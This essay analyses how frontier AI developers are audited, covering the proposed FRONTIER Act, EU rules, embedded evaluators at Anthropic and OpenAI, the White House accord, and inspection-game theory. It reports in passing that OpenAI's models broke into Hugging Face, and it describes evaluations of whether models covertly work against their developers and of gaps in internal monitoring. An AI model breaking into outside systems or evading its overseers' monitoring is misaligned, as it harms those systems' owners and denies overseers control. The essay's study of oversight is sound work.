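The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact trade secrets, security details and some other sensitive material from the copy if it gives its reasons. It must send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. The attorney general, who would take violators to court, would get only the redacted version.

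Suppose this auditor examined the developer from the earlier example, whose engineers used a new model for four weeks before the safety team finished testing it. She would have to decide whether the delay was a material deviation. If so, her report would include the breach and the company's explanation. Otherwise, the report could leave it out, and neither the Under Secretary nor the public would have reason to ask about it.

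### Licensed assessors for the largest developers

A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would conduct an adequacy review, which is harder than checking compliance. The review would have to cover models that only employees use as well as those on sale.

Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. An IVO would therefore have to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against a small chance that the model helps someone make a weapon. There is no agreed method for doing this, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions. That would make it very difficult to show that a client had influenced a lenient assessor.

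Reporting is much tighter than for the compliance audit:

1. **Report.** The IVO sends a report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for a softer draft once it has seen the final version. The IVO may decide to report more often.
2. **Response.** The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems.
3. **Opinion.** Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those plans are adequate.
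4. **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. If officials think that it has removed too much, they can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

If the IVO learns something that invalidates an earlier finding, it must send a further report within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model.

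The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This could work as a backcheck, meaning a second, independent check of a sample of an auditor's work. But the bill does not require a different IVO to do it, and an assessor who repeats her own work is unlikely to find her mistakes. The developer would not be able to choose the date of an extra assessment, but it would not be a surprise inspection, because the IVO gets access by asking for it.

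The bill leaves most of the rules on conflicts of interest to regulations, which the Under Secretary would have to issue within 180 days. The regulations would have to make IVOs report their sources of funding and audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the industry to get a licence, and any subcontractor would have to meet the same conflict rules as the IVO. The ban on paying by results appears only in the section on compliance audits, so it would apply to IVOs only if the regulations extended it to them.

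Independence from the industry will be hard to achieve if the industry is the only customer. If there were six very large developers and three licensed IVOs, each IVO would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it half its income from assessments. A limit on how much an IVO could earn from one client would either force it to find other kinds of work or put it out of business. The bill's sponsors seem aware of this problem. They want the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, and any threats to their independence.

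The threat of losing its licence would push an IVO in the other direction. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO misled her about its methods, did not follow them properly or lost its independence. She would also have to revoke it if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out.

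This gives an IVO good reason to report problems, but perhaps too many. An assessor who lists forty possible weaknesses is protected from blame for almost any failure, but the developer and the Under Secretary would struggle to tell which few mattered. To prevent this, the Under Secretary would need to penalize IVOs for padding their reports as well as for omitting problems, and the bill doesn't require her to do so.

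Lawsuits would hardly deter a careless IVO. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The argument for this immunity is that few firms would assess a frontier model if one mistake could cost them billions of dollars. But financial auditors face lawsuits from people who relied on their reports, and the fear of being sued helps keep them careful. Without that fear, deterrence would depend almost entirely on how willing the Under Secretary was to revoke a licence. If only three IVOs existed, she might hesitate to close one of them.

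### State laws that the bill would override

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party audits for catastrophic risk. The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. California's law requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but not to hire any, so the federal bill would be stricter on that point.

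A drawback of the bill is that states could not experiment with stricter rules. Nobody yet knows which independence rules work for AI auditors. If one state assigned auditors at random while another let developers choose, regulators could compare the results after a few years. Under the bill, they would have to rely on Congress or the Under Secretary to choose good rules the first time. Developers reasonably reply that answering to fifty sets of auditors would waste the time of the few people qualified to do the work.

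### Proposals for stricter independence

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues tie the independence rules to four levels of assurance. A limited audit requires only the usual conflict-of-interest disclosures. A moderate audit requires an accredited auditor who does not rely too heavily on one client, publishes the terms of the engagement, and observes a cooling-off period when moving between the industry and auditing. At the high level, several accredited auditors work with the developer for years, and someone other than the developer must pay them. At the very high level, separately selected teams check the company, probably with government involvement and security clearances.

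The scale is based on the idea that a reader who wants to rule out deliberate deception cannot rely on an auditor who has a reason to overlook it. That is sensible, but the scale bans client payment only at a level that the paper described in January 2026 as very difficult to reach. The paper's near-term goal for the leading companies is the moderate level, where the developer may still pay the auditor. Yet changing who pays requires no new technology, so a government could do it for the simplest audit years before anyone works out how to detect a hidden training run.

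The paper also proposes a non-profit body to oversee the auditors. It would be modeled on the PCAOB, which the US Congress created in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to inspect the auditors of public companies. The new body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At the high level of assurance, an oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audits themselves. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor.

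Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that would probably carry out these audits, including METR and Apollo Research. They have an interest in a large market for auditing, and perhaps in accreditation rules that keep out new competitors. A government should therefore not leave the writing of accreditation rules to them, but their interest isn't a reason to dismiss their proposals, several of which would make their own work harder.

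Evaluators have also begun to set their own standards. In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Evaluators can cite it when they refuse a contract that doesn't meet those conditions. This works only if the developer cannot easily find another evaluator who will accept the same terms, so the standard would have more effect if a regulator refused to count evaluations that fell short of it.

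Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-backed standards body. Such a body could recruit people who understand frontier models and update its rules faster than a legislature. If it also collected fees from all developers and assigned the auditors, no single company could punish an auditor for a critical report. But the auditors would still depend on the industry as a whole, so they might be tough on a company that fell below its competitors' standards but much more lenient about a risky practice all the companies shared.

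### Who should employ the auditor

Letting developers hire their own auditors is the fastest option. A company can sign a contract within weeks, while a government may need a budget, a call for applicants and months of vetting. The White House accord could hardly have moved so quickly without this arrangement. Competing private auditors can also try different methods, and taxpayers do not have to fund them. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone have the necessary expertise and agility.

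A familiar objection to the client-pays model, in which developers choose and pay their own auditors, is that it compromises auditors' independence. Evidence from other industries strongly supports this concern. The problem can arise even when auditors are honest, because a developer can interview several firms and choose the one whose methods are least likely to find anything.

If a regulator appoints the expert instead of the developer, she has more reason to look hard, because her next assignment depends on whether the regulator found her work useful. She may even look too hard, because a regulator that has announced an investigation would prefer her to find something wrong. The EU partly addresses this concern by including past Commission appointments among the ties to consider when judging an expert's independence.

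Regulators and developers recruit from the same small group of people. The Commission can choose freely among experts only if enough of them have no recent contracts with a developer, but most of them got their experience from developers. A longer look-back period would make the experts formally more independent but less familiar with current models. A ban on working for the developer afterwards might be better because it would not exclude anyone for past work, although some experts would refuse an appointment on those terms.

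State-employed experts have no client to please, and a developer cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. They can build up knowledge over many years and handle classified information about weapons that a private firm may not be allowed to see. Besides low pay and the risk of capture, the main objection to relying on them is that their political superiors may be able to suppress their findings. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at CAISSI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

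The same weakness would affect the FRONTIER Act's private assessors. The Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, would appoint the Under Secretary who grants and revokes their licences. Expert panels would advise on these decisions but could not overrule the Under Secretary. An administration that wanted to help or hurt a developer could put pressure on that developer's IVO without giving the developer any orders.

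Congress could fix the most serious problem in the bill by borrowing from the EU and having the Under Secretary assign an IVO to each very large developer from the list of licence holders. The developer could object if it had evidence of a conflict of interest. The bill already lets her charge large developers a fee to cover registration costs, so a similar fee could pay for the assessments. Developers would still bear the cost, but they could not choose their assessors or threaten to switch to another. To limit political pressure, the law could set the length of each assignment in advance and require published reasons for ending one early.

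This change matters less for the annual compliance audit, which checks facts such as whether the safety team ran three tests before employees used a model. A second auditor with the same logs can show that the first one got such a fact wrong. Whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement that logs cannot settle. The bill relies most on the assessor's judgement in the IVO's work, and there too it lets the developer choose and pay the assessor.

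### The rules side by side

| | EU expert evaluating a model | FRONTIER Act compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act IVO | High-level audit proposed by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who selects** | The Commission | The developer | The developer, from licensed bodies | Left open |
| **Who pays** | Not stated; the Commission if it uses procurement | The developer, regardless of results | Not stated; presumably the developer | Someone other than the developer |
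| **Which ties disqualify** | None automatically; the Commission weighs shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts over at least 12 months | A financial interest of either side in the other | Left to regulations; the IVO must show independence from the AI industry | Any direct financial stake that an individual auditor holds in the developer; stricter financial disclosure than at lower levels |
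| **Who receives the report** | The Commission | The developer first, then the Under Secretary; others get a redacted copy | The Under Secretary and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy | An oversight body, unredacted |
| **Who can remove the auditor** | The Commission | The developer, with no stated limits | The developer, with no stated limits; the Under Secretary can revoke the licence | An oversight body, by withdrawing accreditation |

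## What audits and embedded evaluators at AI companies have shown so far

Nearly every outside check of a frontier developer so far has happened because the company agreed to it. The published cases are few, and METR was involved in many of them. They can show that a kind of check is possible and that outsiders found something the company had not told the public, but not how often such checks miss things, because nobody knows what the evaluators overlooked. They also aren't a fair sample, since a company can turn down any check it does not like. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Five weeks later, the company announced that METR's staff were working in its offices.

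### Reviews before the evaluators moved in

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers had to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval, and whatever they learned from an unreleased model counted as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy review is more worrying, because a company that dislikes a finding will often sincerely believe it is inaccurate. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and payment never depended on the results.

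METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that an outsider can find flaws in a company's argument by reading it closely. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion in May but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it that the model could not automate research and development.

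METR published two versions of this review. The first covers the report as METR received it, and the second anticipates Anthropic's corrections. Publishing both lets readers see what the company changed after criticism.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. The companies had to approve any non-public information in the report, but METR stated that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions, with a few exceptions marked in the text.

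Some outsiders have tested a company's defences as well as its models. A METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Later in 2026, outside testers with deep access found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then expanded that monitoring. The OpenAI case is the best evidence so far that an outside check can change what a developer does, but it is only one case, and OpenAI had invited the testers in.

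### The promises of September and the evaluators' conditions

In September, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training and the finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September.

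Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted to be embedded. Outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the argument, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

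On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, the coalition behind the AEF-1 standard, published an open letter with its conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories wanted evaluators to have:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors;
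- direct access to the board and other governing bodies;
- freedom to publish their results;
- protection from retaliation;
- company from other evaluators, with different specialities, at each developer.

If a developer has only one outside team, it can dismiss an unwelcome finding as a view only that team holds, and the team has no one to compare findings with.

### The dispute over publication

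Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 13 October 2026). Anthropic's Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

The companies feared losing trade secrets, because an evaluator who works inside a developer for months will see how it trains its models and might take that knowledge to a competitor. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

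The fear is reasonable, since people move around within this small field. Of the proposed remedies, a ban on working at two companies at once would barely hinder the evaluation, provided that there are enough evaluators. Having an employee sit beside the evaluators would hinder it more, because the employee would learn what they were looking for and colleagues might be less frank in front of him.

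Redactions cause a harder problem. Another person with experience of the companies told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk may also be intellectual property the developer considers crucial. For example, how much AI is speeding up a company's own research may be the most important fact for predicting how soon more dangerous models will arrive, and a competitor would pay a great deal to know how the company achieved that speedup.

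The negotiations were still about editorial restrictions in October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from its newer evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

### METR inside Anthropic

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. Anthropic has compared the team to resident bank examiners, although a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings. It can, however, require narrow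 redactions of sensitive information.

Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, both with less access than METR. Anthropic's requirements for an evaluator include independence, which means not owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. Accenture's independence is open to question because in December 2025 it set up a business group with Anthropic to help large companies use Claude. Accenture is big enough not to depend on Anthropic's money, but it has a commercial interest in not telling its clients that Claude is unsafe.

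METR published two documents on 5 November. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. METR was able to publish this finding, even though a company might prefer to keep such a finding private.

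METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

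METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust. They still can't check METR's reasoning about the redacted evidence. METR thought that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

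A good remedy would be to show the unredacted report to a second group with no stake in Anthropic, such as a regulator or a panel of cleared experts. The public would then have a second opinion on the redacted parts, and Anthropic would not have to reveal them to its competitors.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a separate subject: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two specialise in understanding models' behaviour.

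| Agreement | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Close to an employee's, for six people | METR decides, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff, for six people over four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
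| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its training and monitoring | Independent, subject to redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents, for six weeks | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
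| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR's assessment covers reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. METR can set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected. It has reached a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to test the company's monitoring again.

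The terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI are narrower than Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* said that Transluce's access was not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Under the agreement's oddest term, Transluce will examine at least one model that only employees use but is not allowed to publish any results about it. Internal use was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators, so the public will not see the findings for which it most needs an insider. Transluce can still bring its complete findings and any disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This arrangement partly meets the open letter's condition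 about access to the board.

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which would itself be informative to readers. In principle, the restriction is a sensible safeguard against gossip.

Apollo may learn few awkward facts from talking to OpenAI's employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wanted to tell them that her team had skipped a safety test would hesitate. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations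 seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that people should welcome the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but recognise that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. That seems right. The four organisations are well qualified, and a year earlier some of this work would have needed OpenAI's written approval before publication.

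### Money, staff and the power to end the arrangement

Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. METR says it accepts no funding from frontier developers. These rules remove the most obvious temptation that arises when a company pays its own auditor. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role, however, looked much like contract work, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do excellent work for OpenAI's researchers, but that work should not count as an audit.

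Unpaid evaluators can still depend on a company for access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it negotiates the fuller assessment. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce employees who take part. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people who will see secret models. But OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a known critic.

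The companies can also end these arrangements. No law requires Anthropic to keep METR in its offices, and OpenAI can let the pilots run out. Ending them would bring bad publicity, which may be a strong deterrent while AI safety is in the news but a weak one when it isn't.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

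*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports more specific doubts about outside evaluators. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. Some critics object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI. METR said that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended, and AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small.

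The timing resolves the objection to the investigation but not the one to METR's new work at OpenAI, because a committee of the same board hears assessors' complaints. METR could address this by keeping the investigator off the project. Social ties are harder to manage because they affect nearly everyone with the right skills. METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic in public, which counts in its favour, but a few critical reviews can't reveal what it might have left out because of friendships.

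The US government has its own testers at CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and critics who distrust the evaluators might prefer them. But a request that CAISSI officials report informally to a White House office, covered by PBS News, has raised doubts about their independence too. No one has shown that informal reporting changed a test result. Still, the White House has staked some of its reputation on a voluntary agreement with the developers, so it has a reason to prefer reassuring results. Formal reporting would at least leave a record if officials ignored a warning.

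### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to two. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the wording.

By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". It must also announce how it will introduce internal controls, partly to stop models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance with the accord.

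An auditor who starts work on 31 December would have only one month before the board committee meets, less time than Transluce has for a narrow pilot. The company's internal standards are due on the last day the committee can meet, so the committee may have to review compliance with rules the company has only just adopted, which would probably mean reviewing plans for compliance.

Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that hired an auditor on time but received the report in 2028 would still have met the published deadline. The accord sets no penalty for a company that hires no auditor.

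It also does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out. An audit firm could help design a developer's controls and then give them a favourable report, or agree to examine only the controls most likely to pass. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real and may let some companies claim they have already kept their promises. OpenAI, for instance, has presented its four pilots as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord, although none of them covers the company's safety practices as a whole.

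### Amodei's proposals for a law

In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed replacing much of this with legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a dangerous training run. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not support a general pause.

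A compulsory wait would give evaluators time they now lack to report before the company acts. Transluce's six-week pilot would fit into a 60-day wait, but Apollo's four-month assessment would not fit even into 90 days. Evaluators would have to do much of their work while the model was still in training, which is another reason to embed them in the company.

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. Large developers can afford evaluators more easily than small ones. The objection would be much weaker if the law applied only to companies whose spending exceeds a high threshold, as the strictest parts of the FRONTIER Act would.

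### Two laws that already require audits

Some laws outside frontier AI already require audits. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using software to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias by race and sex within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

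In the 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance with the law by having 155 students look at the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The law covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit report therefore can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law, uses no such tool or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

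The published audits also reported suspiciously good results. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination, and nearly all the published ratios were above that threshold. The tools may have been fair, but employers with poor results could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply to them. Voluntary checks of AI developers have the same problem, because the public sees only the audits that companies agree to.

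New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and the helpline misdirected three-quarters of them.

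A law on frontier AI could avoid the worst of these faults. A threshold based on computing power and revenue is much clearer than one based on how much software assists a decision, and a regulator can keep a list of five or ten companies. But such a law could not rely on complaints, because a rejected job applicant rarely knows that software was responsible, and a chatbot user is even less likely to know that the developer skipped a test.

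The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an audit every year. The companies choose and pay their auditors, but under fairly strict rules. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months and must not do so in the following 12. It may audit the same platform for no more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to data and premises.

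Unless the auditor's opinion is fully positive, the report must recommend improvements. The platform then has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. It must publish both the report and its response within three months of receiving the report. The first reports appeared in November 2024 and covered services that the Commission had designated in 2023, starting with a list of 19. Most of the auditors were large accounting or consulting firms.

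These audits have given the public far more information than most platforms used to volunteer, but the Commission did not wait for them before investigating X. It opened its investigation in December 2023. In July 2024, months before X's first audit report was public, it announced its preliminary view that X had broken the law. The case ended in December 2025 with a €120 million fine, the first under the Act. One case can't show that the audits add little, but it suggests that a regulator with its own investigators should not leave the search for violations to auditors the companies choose.

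### Whether any of these checks was unannounced

None of the assessments inside AI companies was a surprise. OpenAI knew when Transluce's staff would arrive and had to approve each of them. METR's team already works on site at Anthropic, so the company has no arrival to prepare for, but it knows who the evaluators are.

An on-site evaluator can still surprise a company by reading records it didn't expect her to check, and she can do so more often if she doesn't have to ask first. METR has access close to that of an Anthropic employee, so it can presumably consult many of the company's records without explaining why. Transluce must ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material, so OpenAI gets notice of each new line of enquiry.

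In the earlier example, a developer's engineers began using a model on 2 March, four weeks before the safety team finished its tests. An evaluator who could browse the company's usage records might find this breach while looking for something else. An evaluator whose agreement covered only the quality of the tests would see three good reports. If she asked for the usage records, her request would reveal her suspicion to the company.

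The only unannounced checks among these cases took place in New York, where neither the students nor the comptroller's staff needed permission to read a website or call a helpline. The difference between one violation and 17 is better evidence for having someone else repeat the check than for the value of surprise, because the city's own department could have read the same websites without telling anyone.

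## What theory predicts about surprise and about auditors' incentives

No outside check inside an AI company has been unannounced, so nobody has measured what surprise would add. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will choose, offers predictions. Its models leave out most of what happens in a real company, but they show which quantities matter and how much.

### The inspection game

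In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources decides whether to inspect, and an inspectee decides whether to break a rule. In the simplest version, neither knows what the other has chosen. Researchers began to study these games in the 1960s to plan arms control, and later applied them to accounting, insurance and pollution, according to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

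Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by using a new model before its safety tests are complete. An inspection costs the regulator $1 million and has a 50% chance of detecting the violation. A developer that is caught keeps its gain but pays a $100 million penalty to the treasury. An undetected violation does $20 million of harm to the public, which detection would prevent. The average results, in millions of dollars, are:

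| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator inspects** | Regulator −1, developer 0 | Regulator −11, developer −40 |
| **Regulator stays away** | Regulator 0, developer 0 | Regulator −20, developer +10 |

If the regulator always inspected, the developer would always comply, and the regulator would pay $1 million per inspection without finding any violations. The regulator would then do better not to inspect, but if it never inspected, the developer would violate, and the regulator would want to inspect again. Each player can respond to the other's predictable choice in a way that makes that choice a mistake.

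The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. If the regulator inspects with probability p, a violation earns the developer 10 − 50p on average. Complying earns zero, so the two are equal when p is 20%. If the developer violates with probability v, the regulator loses 1 + 10v on average if it inspects and 20v if it doesn't. These losses are equal when v is 10%, so in equilibrium the regulator inspects 20% of the time and the developer breaks the rule 10% of the time.

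In theory, the size of the penalty does not affect how often the developer violates. Doubling it to $200 million leaves the violation rate at 10%, because the regulator responds to the developer's greater caution by inspecting half as often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) notes that this "paradox of penalties" holds up only partly in laboratory experiments. Higher penalties did lead to fewer inspections, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. Larger fines therefore probably do some good in practice.

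Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applied the game to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A passenger has nothing to gain from dodging the fare if the chance of an inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, that chance is one in twenty. Munich's real figures roughly fitted the formula, but the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, when in equilibrium they should have covered all of it. One of Avenhaus's explanations is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work.

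### Announcing the rate but not the date

The regulator can do much better than this equilibrium if it can commit to a chance of inspection. If it announces a 21% chance and the developer believes it, the developer's best choice is always to comply. The regulator then spends an average of $210,000, whereas in the mixed equilibrium it loses $2 million. *Inspector Leadership* (1996) examines games of this kind, in which the inspector credibly announces its strategy.

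The promise to inspect is hard to keep, because once every company complies, inspectors will find no violations and someone will propose cutting their budget. A law that fixed the inspection rate, with dates drawn by public lottery, would make the promise more credible.

Fixing the number of visits causes another problem, because a company that has had them all knows no more are coming. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), an inspectee facing a committed inspector behaves legally only while inspections remain. A developer that is due one visit a year and gets it in March can break the rules until January without risking another. Deciding at random each month whether to visit would avoid this, since a visit in March would not make one in April less likely, but the regulator would not know in advance how many inspections it would have to pay for.

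### The deterrence condition

To decide how often to inspect, a regulator needs four quantities:

- **p** is the chance of an inspection;
- **d** is the chance that an inspection detects a violation;
- **F** is the penalty;
- **g** is the gain from violating.

A violator gains g whatever happens and loses F with probability p × d, so on average it ends up with g − p × d × F. A company that complies ends up with zero. Violating therefore does not pay if:

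**p × d × F ≥ g**

In the example, g is $10 million, F is $100 million and d is 0.5, so a 20% chance of inspection is just enough. Suppose six weeks' notice lets staff tidy the files, so that d falls to 0.1. The regulator would then have to inspect every time to get the same deterrence, at five times the cost. If d fell any further, even a visit every time would not be enough at that penalty. With a log that nobody can alter, d would stay at 0.5 despite the notice.

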